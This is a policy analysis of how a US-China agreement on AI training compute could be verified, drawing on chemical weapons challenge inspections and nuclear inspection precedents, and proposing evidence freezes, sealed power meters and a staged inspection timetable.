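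A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises the lesson that John Walker, a British official, drew from trial inspections at British government sites: "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided."

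The rules protect secrets less well after the visit. If the inspected state agrees, the requesting state may send an observer, who can contact the requesting state's embassy throughout. The final report goes to every member, although the inspected state can ask for unrelated secrets to be removed, and the most detailed findings stay with the OPCW.

Reaching a verdict is also harder than starting an inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the negotiators disagreed about whether the Council or each state should judge compliance. The voting rules imply that the Council can, but a finding needs the votes of two-thirds of its 41 members, so 14 could block it.

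### Why nobody has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Instead, members had asked for missions designed for each case, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

Sudan's case suggests that little has changed since. The United States concluded that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024, and in July 2026 it demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that the United States rejected Sudan's plan to investigate itself through a national committee. Sudan denies the accusation.

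But in October the Council was still treating the matter as a request for clarification, according to an EU statement in Lebanon24's *ملف كيماوي السودان أصبح قضية قائمة*. In late November the OPCW was waiting for the results of Sudan's own investigation. The OPCW's head complained that nobody had given the organisation detailed information, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).

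Tucker writes that states might hesitate to request an inspection for political reasons, to protect intelligence sources, or for fear that the other side will demand an inspection in return. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but had never requested an inspection there. Some members portrayed challenge inspections as an abuse of political power, a view that John Bolton, an American official, publicly rejected.

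The lack of a challenge inspection in Syria is harder to explain. Reports of chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the convention in 2013. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, says that members should normally have requested a challenge inspection, but "no member country was willing to do it". In 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that the arms-control specialist Paul Walker asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if its intelligence was specific enough to choose targets.

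One plausible explanation is that governments preferred other options. They could send a specially designed mission, impose sanctions or act on their own intelligence without publishing their evidence or risking an inconclusive report. The convention's designers hoped that the threat of inspection would deter cheating. The threat may have deterred some states, but if the accusations are right, it did not deter Syria or Sudan.

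Practical problems would also slow an inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies. In November 2026 the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The weapons expert Greg Koblentz said in the same report that the shortage would prevent new investigations, including one in Sudan.

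### Test-ban and nuclear inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol also allow visits outside the usual schedule, but these visits start in different ways.

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection | Nuclear complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A member state | A member state | The agency |
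| Vote | 31 of 41 can stop it | 30 of 51 must approve it | None |
| Timing | At least 12 hours' notice | Arrival within 6 days of the request | Usually 24 hours' notice, or 2 during another visit to the site |
| Use so far | None | None, because the treaty is not in force | Regular |

Under the test-ban treaty, a state can help protect an ally from inspection by abstaining, since 22 abstentions would be enough to block one. The rule guards states against unfounded requests, but it would probably make a justified inspection of a powerful state very difficult.

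The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access than ordinary nuclear inspections do. The agency can use this access to check that a declared site has no hidden nuclear activity, or to resolve an inconsistency in what a state has reported. If there is an inconsistency, the agency normally asks the state for an explanation before visiting, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. States can request managed access to protect commercial secrets.

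Complementary access is politically easier because no government has to accuse another. Inspectors visit many countries this way every year, so a visit does not imply guilt. This is probably the most useful precedent for AI, but the full Additional Protocol is mainly for states without nuclear weapons, and the United States accepted it with a national security exception. Its record elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would accept at their most valuable AI sites.

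### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to the convention, until defectors exposed it. States spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American rejection of the protocol to concern about proprietary information. War on the Rocks also cites disputes over biodefence and export controls. This broader explanation seems more likely, since a government may find it easier to cite its companies' secrets than its own defence research. Better protection for trade secrets might therefore not have saved the protocol.

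An AI agreement could face the same mixture of objections. A data centre may hold both a company's code and a military program, and a dispute over chip exports could spread to the inspections. Managed access addresses only the objections about secrecy, and it requires both sides to believe it works.

### What an AI site could hide

Some of the rules for chemical weapons inspections would defeat an AI inspection. Letting a site cover its computers and log them off does little harm when inspectors are looking for nerve agent in a tank, but at an AI site the evidence is on the computers. An operator could reasonably turn a screen away from inspectors, but should not be able to log off, restart or disconnect a machine they may want to check.

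| What the operator hides | What it could offer instead |
|---|---|
| Control-room screens | The readings for the days in question |
| Customers' names on racks | Code numbers that match the chip declaration |
| A hall that an unrelated tenant uses | A chip count and proof that the hall has no fast link to the rest of the site |
| Code, weights, data and customers' text | A check in a sealed room, with a yes/no answer |
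| Cable routes and backup power | Nothing, unless they bear on the suspicion |

Inspectors could sometimes use a calculation instead of access to rule out a violation. Suppose that a site like the example cluster also had a separate hall of 10,000 chips, which it rented to a bank. At full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, less than a sixth of the 5 × 10²⁶ limit. If inspectors had confirmed the number of chips and that no fast link connected them to other chips, they would not need to examine the bank's machines. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same chips could exceed the limit in 28 hours, so the hall's operator would have to show what they had been doing.

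Wasil and colleagues include employee interviews and document audits among the possible inspections of AI developers. Interviews could help explain a gap in a log, but engineers answering an open question may reveal more than any form requires. The operator could ask inspectors to limit their questions to particular dates and jobs, and to let one of its lawyers sit in. That would protect its methods, but it would also discourage employees from reporting a breach.

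### Freezing the evidence

Chemical traces can last long enough for inspectors to find them. In 2013, a UN team sent to Ghouta, near Damascus, after a chemical attack came under sniper fire and reached the area only on its second attempt. Uzumcu recounts that the team still collected environmental and biomedical samples, which the OPCW divided between two laboratories. Both found evidence of sarin, a nerve agent. The traces of an underground nuclear test fade sooner. Half of the xenon-133, one of the gases that inspectors look for, decays in about five days.

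Digital evidence can be destroyed in seconds. An operator can make an encrypted disk unreadable by deleting its key, and a chip's working memory is lost when the power goes off. The 12 hours' notice in the chemical convention would therefore leave far too much time to destroy evidence, and watching the gates would not prevent it. Someone could also take a drive holding a trillion-weight model off the site in a private car, which inspectors may not search.

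An AI agreement would therefore need a freeze that takes effect as soon as the operator receives notice, before any inspector travels. Equipment already on site could start it when it received a signed signal:

1. Block the deletion of logs, saved copies of models and encryption keys, and turn off any automatic clearing of old files.
2. Save the list of running jobs and the network records.
3. Copy the memory of servers that the signal selects at random.
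4. Cut off remote control from outside the site, except for safety systems.
5. Keep chips and storage drives on site until inspectors have checked the seals and serial numbers.

Suppose an undeclared job was using 10,000 of the example cluster's 100,000 chips. The cluster has 12,500 servers with eight chips each. By the same calculation as for missing chips, a random sample of 29 servers would include at least one running the job about 95% of the time.

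At 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the copies would take up about 19 terabytes. They could contain weights or customers' messages, so they should be opened only inside a sealed room. The operator must also get no warning, because it could then stop the hidden job before the equipment copied anything.

If the job had already ended, inspectors would have to rely on records of what the chips did earlier. For a suspicious period of ten days, they could check 29 of the 240 hours, chosen at random. This would give them at least the same chance of catching a hidden job that ran for a tenth of the time, provided the records covered every chip. Wasil and colleagues think inspections of data centres will probably catch forbidden training only if the chips keep activity logs.

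The freeze should stop deletion but let the computing continue. Stopping every chip for the full 204 hours of the chemical timetable would lose the laboratory 20.4 million chip-hours, or more than 9% of its 90-day run. A rival could then slow the laboratory by requesting inspections. The chemical rules similarly forbid inspectors monitoring the exits from unreasonably delaying a site's normal work.

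An operator might still sabotage the equipment and blame a power cut. The damage would be limited if the operator had to commit to its logs regularly, say every minute, before any suspicion arose, because it could then delete an old entry only by leaving a visible gap. The agreement could count an unexplained gap as a failed check. It could also require a second copy of the logs in another building, so that a real fault would rarely destroy both copies.

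How much an inspection exposes depends almost entirely on these limits. The scores below assume that the rival state learns whatever the inspectors learn, and that it does not yet know the exact chip count. The last column is for a cloud site of the same size.

| Form of the inspection | Site and capacity | Hardware efficiency | Algorithms, architecture, data and weights | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
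| Perimeter only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through halls with covered screens and labels | 3/4 | 0/1 | 0 | 0/3 |
| The same, with sampled servers and logs in a sealed room | 3/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Unrestricted access to rooms and machines | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An observer from the rival state could see enough during the walk to raise the site and capacity score to 4. The agreement could keep the observer outside the halls, but then the requesting state would have less reason to trust the result.

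### Fishing and delay

A state might request an inspection mainly to look around a rival's newest computing cluster. The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to prevent this kind of abuse by requiring evidence with each request and limiting inspectors to investigating the stated suspicion. After the inspection, the convention's Executive Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and whether it should pay some of the cost.

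The duty to give reasons and the narrow scope would work just as well for AI. Payment would barely deter a superpower, because the bill would be tiny compared with the value of a rival's secrets. An agreement between two states would also have no 41-member council to block a bad request. A small panel from third countries could do so if both sides trusted its members. A yearly quota on inspections would need no judge, but it might run out when a state most needs an inspection.

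Negotiations over access can also give a cheating state time to remove evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an operator could have five days between notice and entry. Firm deadlines are worth copying, but they would have to be much shorter for an AI site, and the freeze would have to begin before any talks. Both states could also agree in advance on a perimeter and a list of sensitive rooms for each declared site. This would leave little to negotiate during a crisis, but a rival could learn from the list which rooms mattered most.

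### Refusal

Inspectors cannot force their way into a powerful state. Russia stopped on-site inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries promised to respect the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons, but without inspections it was harder to confirm that they did.

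Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must report how much access they received. Members can restrict an offender's rights or take a serious case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Sudan has faced American sanctions and was left out of the new African group on the Executive Council, but inspectors still had not received the access the United States demanded.

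For AI, the War on the Rocks article proposes that states agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. They could treat a refusal that lasts beyond a fixed number of hours as a breach. The main penalty would probably be that the other side also stopped observing the compute limit. This threat is credible, but carrying it out would end the agreement, so a state might tolerate several refusals first. Smaller penalties, such as a temporary cut in the offender's permitted computing, would let the state respond sooner, but they would work only if the offender complied.

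### Making the right usable

The fear of retaliation could be even stronger between two AI powers than among the chemical convention's 193 members. If either power requested an inspection of one of its rival's sites, it would expect the rival to request an inspection of its own best laboratory. Tucker reports a concern among officials and analysts that inspection rights lose credibility when they go unused, and this could happen quickly under an AI agreement.

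Practice inspections might help. Britain, the United States, India, Pakistan and several other countries have held trial challenge inspections, mostly with teams of about ten people. AI powers could start with trials at a commercial data centre that held little secret work. They would learn whether the covers, the freeze and the sealed room worked before one state had to accuse another.

START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, combined routine visits with short-notice inspections of suspect activity. It is a closer model for two AI powers than a treaty with 193 members. If states made some short-notice visits every year regardless of suspicion, an extra one would attract less attention, and a state could request it without revealing its intelligence.

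The agreement could also leave the decision to inspect to technical staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. War on the Rocks describes a jointly governed secretariat that would compare chip records with other monitoring and request managed access when the evidence suggested a breach. A government would then not have to make the accusation itself. The secretariat's right to inspect could also go unused, however, unless both sides had accepted the triggers in advance, neither side could withhold funding, and inspectors had standing permission to enter.

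## Which measures to make routine and which to keep for suspicion

A request for access is easier to make, and harder to dismiss as spying, when a routine check has already found something odd. Negotiators therefore have to choose which measures to run all the time and which to use only when there is reason to suspect a breach. The choice depends on the rule being verified, because even a measure that exposes nothing sensitive is wasted effort if it cannot help show whether a state followed that rule.

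Daley supplies a suitable test case, in which the United States and China must declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, any training run above a set amount of compute. Unlike the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier calculations, this rule does not restrict the size of a run and only gives the other side warning.

If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the example laboratory would have to declare its run of 3.1 × 10²⁶. Sites with fewer than about 3,000 H100-class chips could stay outside the agreement, because they would need more than a year to reach the threshold even at full 16-bit speed.

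### The sorting rule

Negotiators can put each measure through four tests and stop at the first that applies.

1. Exclude the measure if it does not help show whether a state declared every run above the threshold.
2. Exclude it if the inspected party could not undo the loss and a working sealed process could give the same answer.
3. Make it routine if no secret scores above 1 and regular use adds proof.
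4. Keep it for suspicion if a secret scores 2 or more but the answer could settle a dispute.

A measure's scores must include what a rival could work out by combining its output with that of the routine measures. The table lists measures roughly from least to most exposing, based on each one's highest score. As before, it assumes that the rival state receives the output from the example cluster, and a figure after a slash applies if the protection fails. The scores for logs, code, data and weights are for an unreleased model.

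| Measure | What the rival receives | Secrets exposed | What it helps to prove | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short site declaration | Address, owner, rough capacity | None | Where to look | Routine |
| Timed location check | A chip's approximate location | None | The chip has not gone far | Routine |
| Sealed site meter | Yes/no: do registered jobs explain the load? | Site 0/1, hardware 0/2, algorithms 0/2 | Chips declared idle are idle | Routine |
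| Sealed training detector | Yes/no: did training pass a set number of chip-hours? | Site 0/2, hardware 0/3, architecture 0/2 | Other work is not disguised training | Routine once chips can sign their readings |
| Sealed rerun of training | Yes/no | Hardware, algorithms, architecture, data and weights 0/4 | The record matches the computation | Routine once it works |
| Advance declaration of a run | Site, starting month, compute band | Hardware 1, algorithms 1, capability 1 | Nothing alone, but it gives inspectors a claim to check | Routine |
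| Monthly electricity total | One number | Site 1, hardware 1, algorithms up to 2 with a chip count | Whether the site was busy | Suspicion |
| Site load every minute | Load curve | Site 1, hardware 2, algorithms 2 with a chip count | When the site was busy | Suspicion |
| Exact compute total | One number | Hardware 1, algorithms 2, architecture 1 | Nothing alone, but the claim is precise | Suspicion |
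| Chip count with sampled serial numbers | Number of chips | Site 3/4, hardware 0/1 | The most the site could compute | Routine, as an exception |
| Rack load every minute | Load curve for each rack | Site 2, hardware 3 | How many racks a job used | Suspicion |
| Nine chip counters every second | All readings | Site 2, hardware 3, architecture 2 | Which chips were training | Suspicion |
| Random data samples | Documents | Data 3 | Nothing about undeclared runs | Excluded |
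| Training log | Log entries | Hardware, algorithms and architecture 3, data and weights 2 | Whether the steps add up to the total | Suspicion |
| Code review | The programs | Hardware, algorithms and architecture 4, data 3 | What a disputed job does | Suspicion until sealed reruns work |
| Copy of the data | All the data | Data 4, algorithms 1, architecture 1 | Nothing about undeclared runs | Excluded |
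| Copy of the weights | The model | Weights 4, architecture 3, algorithms 1, data 1 | Nothing about undeclared runs | Excluded |

The chip count is an exception to the rule, since it scores 3 for site and capacity. It stays routine because no other check at the site works without it, and rivals can already estimate a large commercial site's capacity fairly well from satellite images. Inspectors can limit the exposure by counting all the chips once and then checking only samples.

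The sealed site meter does not appear in the earlier tables. It compares the electricity that the computing equipment uses with the operator's register of jobs, which is held under a cryptographic commitment. If the seal failed, the rival would see the load minute by minute, so the meter's scores after the slash come from the row for minute-by-minute load. Baker and colleagues say that suitable sensors still have to be designed or found, but a power meter is simple enough for both sides to take apart.

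The advance declaration gives hints about when the chips will be busy, how efficient the laboratory is and how good its next model may be. It should leave out the end date, because a rival that knew the length of the run could estimate how much compute it used.

### A routine quarter

At the example cluster, the agreement would work like this while nothing is wrong.

1. Inspectors count the chips once, then return at short notice to sample serial numbers. Timed location checks cover the months in between. Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could start within about a year and could also help monitor international agreements.
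2. A month before the run, China or the United States declares the site, the starting month and a band of 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory enters the exact total and the dates in the register, which the rival does not see.
3. Once a day, the meter reports whether the register explains the load.
4. After the run, software on the site does the compute accounting and releases a yes/no answer.

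The accounting matters because a site with all its chips in use could hide a second run behind the declared one without changing the metered load. Assuming 50% utilisation, as before, the declared run leaves about 44 million chip-hours unexplained. That is enough for at most 7.9 × 10²⁵ operations at the same utilisation, which is too few for an undeclared run above the threshold.

That margin is small, because if a hidden run used 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same hours. An honest laboratory could then fail the check, and the secretariat would need another sealed reading, such as how busy the chips' arithmetic circuits were.

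### When the load does not fit

A run at full 8-bit speed would need about 14 million chip-hours to reach the threshold. The meter could raise its alarm at half that, or 7 million unexplained chip-hours within 90 days. A working chip in the example cluster draws about 0.82 kilowatts more than an idle one, which gives

unexplained chip-hours = unexplained energy above idle ÷ 0.82 kilowatt-hours

Suppose the declared run has ended and the register lists no work for the next month. The computing load sits at about 23 megawatts, then jumps to 105. The alarm goes off after 70 hours, when the site has used 5.7 million kilowatt-hours more than idle chips would have.

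A joint secretariat like the one Daley proposes would then make a series of requests. In the timetable below, staff from third countries would read the sensitive material and tell the two states only their conclusions.

| Hours after the alarm | Request | When the process goes further | Highest score if staff leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Freeze on logs, keys and saved models | Always | 0 |
| 24 | Written explanation | The explanation needs checking | 1 |
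| 48 | Minute-by-minute load for the days in question | The pattern does not settle the matter | 2 |
| 96 | Committed log entries for those days | The log conflicts with the load or the chip count | 3 |
| 144 | Code of the disputed job, read on the operator's machines | Never | 4 |
| 168 | None: the secretariat gives its finding | | |

Suppose the operator replies that it is training a smaller model, planned at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and that somebody forgot to register the job. The agreement allows a run of that size without a declaration. The load is flat apart from short drops, which is consistent with training but doesn't show the planned size, so the secretariat opens the log for those days.

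The entries show about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. At that rate the job would finish after 23 days, and it would pass the threshold only if it ran for 29. The loss started near 12, as expected for random weights, so the laboratory is not secretly extending its earlier run. Nobody can verify what the laboratory intends to do on day 24, but the meter will show whether the load falls. The secretariat closes the case without inspecting the code and sets a new alarm for day 24.

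The verifier would inspect the code only if the records contradicted each other, for example if the log showed a job running on half the chips while the load showed all of them working.

### Triggers, burden of proof and a fixed end

Besides the meter's alarm, the agreement could treat unmatched serial numbers or an unexplained gap in the committed log as triggers. The requesting state would then need no further evidence. If it suspects a site or run that no instrument covers, it should have to show the secretariat evidence, such as satellite images of a building with enough power for several thousand chips.

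It is uncertain how small a hidden site outsiders could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the threshold. According to the paper, this figure rests on a single analysis, and researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A site of that size would need at least 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full 16-bit speed, so intelligence agencies would have some time to notice it.

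Once a trigger is established, the burden moves to the inspected state, which must account for just enough chip-hours to bring the unexplained total below 7 million. Without this limit, an alarm about one job would let inspectors ask about all of them.

A state may refuse a verification measure. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that refusal means a substantive breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a procedural breach. The second option seems better here because an honest state could have good reasons to refuse access to code, and treating it as a proven cheat would make the agreement less attractive to sign.

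The process should end after 168 hours with one of three findings: explained, unresolved or breach. By then the site would have run for about ten days and could have done 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full 16-bit speed, which is still below the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, the job would pass the threshold before the finding only if it averaged more than about 59% of the chips' peak speed. A hidden job on fewer than about 3,200 chips would never set off the alarm, though it would need roughly a year to reach the threshold at full 16-bit speed.

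An unresolved case could lead to sealed meters on every rack for the next 90 days, but not to further requests about the same event. For a breach, Daley suggests graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He argues that a finding made after a state has trained and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify how to respond to a breach, nor does much of the technical work, and negotiators may find it harder to agree on a response than on the meter.

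### Is a compute total worth verifying?

One objection is that this effort verifies the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues caution that even perfect proof that a run stayed below a set number of operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger. Algorithmic progress would also weaken any fixed threshold, and Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it is allowed to reason for longer. Cankaya's sealed-room design instead checks whether a particular computation was allowed, which would suit rules on tests or safeguards better than checking a total.

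The objection is strong against a permanent cap but weaker against a duty to give warning, because a very large training run still suggests that a more capable model may be coming. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because developers need it. But a warning threshold would need regular revision, and each revision could reopen negotiations over the whole agreement.

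David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, went much further in September 2026, arguing that nobody could check whether China honoured any commitment on AI. He said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the first three, which are technical, until research makes substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

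Their case depends on the layers being independent. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If all three relied on the same false list of chips, the combined chance could be close to 60%, or close to zero. A real scheme would fall between the independent case and the shared-list case.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, also concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and think states could verify some rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

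Sacks is therefore roughly right about what technical devices can prove today against a determined state. He is less convincing about "any" commitment, because inspectors could already count chips at large, visible sites. A duty to declare training runs can also work with weaker verification than a pause, because a state that fails to detect another's breach loses a warning but can continue its own work.

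In their joint US-Chinese paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues take a middle position, treating oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. In the ranking table, declarations, counts and inspections fit best under oversight, sealed reruns and zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and meters and chip features under infrastructure. Most of the measures usable now are forms of oversight, although most of those that would best protect secrets belong to the other two groups. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more testing, with public authorities and industry involved.

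### Where the talks stand

The diplomacy has not reached this point. After their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments agreed to pursue talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks. With those controls excluded, a chip register would be hard to negotiate because China is likely to worry about smuggled chips.

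Days later the two presidents set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that by mid-November the channel was still not working and officials relied on direct contact between senior figures. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release. Such exchanges would not be verification, but they could build skills that verification needs.

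Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced any talks on verifying a limit or a declaration.

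The prospects for a treaty look poor. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Associated Press reported that a Chinese account linked to state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies.

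That complaint reflects a practical gap. 李 and 赫德林 note in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, published in Singapore's *Zaobao*, that no American federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Those rules might therefore not cover a model that a developer kept for internal use. Either state would need a reliable way to learn of a training run before it could declare the run in advance.

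Researchers can work on verification before diplomats reach an agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges verification a suitable subject for joint work. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists from both countries to work out how independent checks could protect weights and trade secrets. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. As Daley points out, scientists spent two decades testing methods for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on it, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

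### What would change the sorting

If sealed reruns worked for training, they would become routine, and human inspectors would no longer need to read logs or code. Harack and colleagues say this would require narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run private computations. A rerun that failed to match would still need an explanation, so negotiators might keep a right to open the few log entries around the mismatch. Both states would also be relying on a single safeguard to protect nearly all their secrets.

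If trust fell, the inspected state would start to use the scores after the slash. The sealed meter would then score 2, the training detector 3 and the rerun 4, and all three would drop out of routine use. The remaining measures could show how many chips a site had but not what the chips were doing, just when the other side would want more access.

If a quarrel threatened to end the monitoring, the parties could keep some of it by raising the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, the chip count alone would be enough to rule out a larger run on the example cluster in any 90-day period, because the cluster can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time at 16-bit speed. But the laboratory would no longer have to declare its run, so the rival would get less warning. An agreement could set out this fallback in advance.

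Better measures may not restore trust if the distrust has other causes. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "further", fear of losing the lead will be a reason to reject any agreement, however little sensitive information its verification measures expose.

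A rule about the use of models would change the table most. Suppose both states may offer the public only models that have passed agreed tests of whether they help with weapons of mass destruction. Training totals and a site's load would hardly matter. The routine checks would become network taps, sealed reruns of randomly chosen answers, and a sealed test of the weights that released only a pass or a fail. These would expose little if they worked as designed, but customers' messages would pass through the sealed room, so customer data would score 0/4. The rule could not restrict a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

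The understanding about human control of military decisions also governs how AI is used. A model that helps choose targets can run on a few machines inside a military network, where metering power or counting chips would not reveal it. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The only restraint the two presidents reportedly share may therefore be among the hardest to verify.
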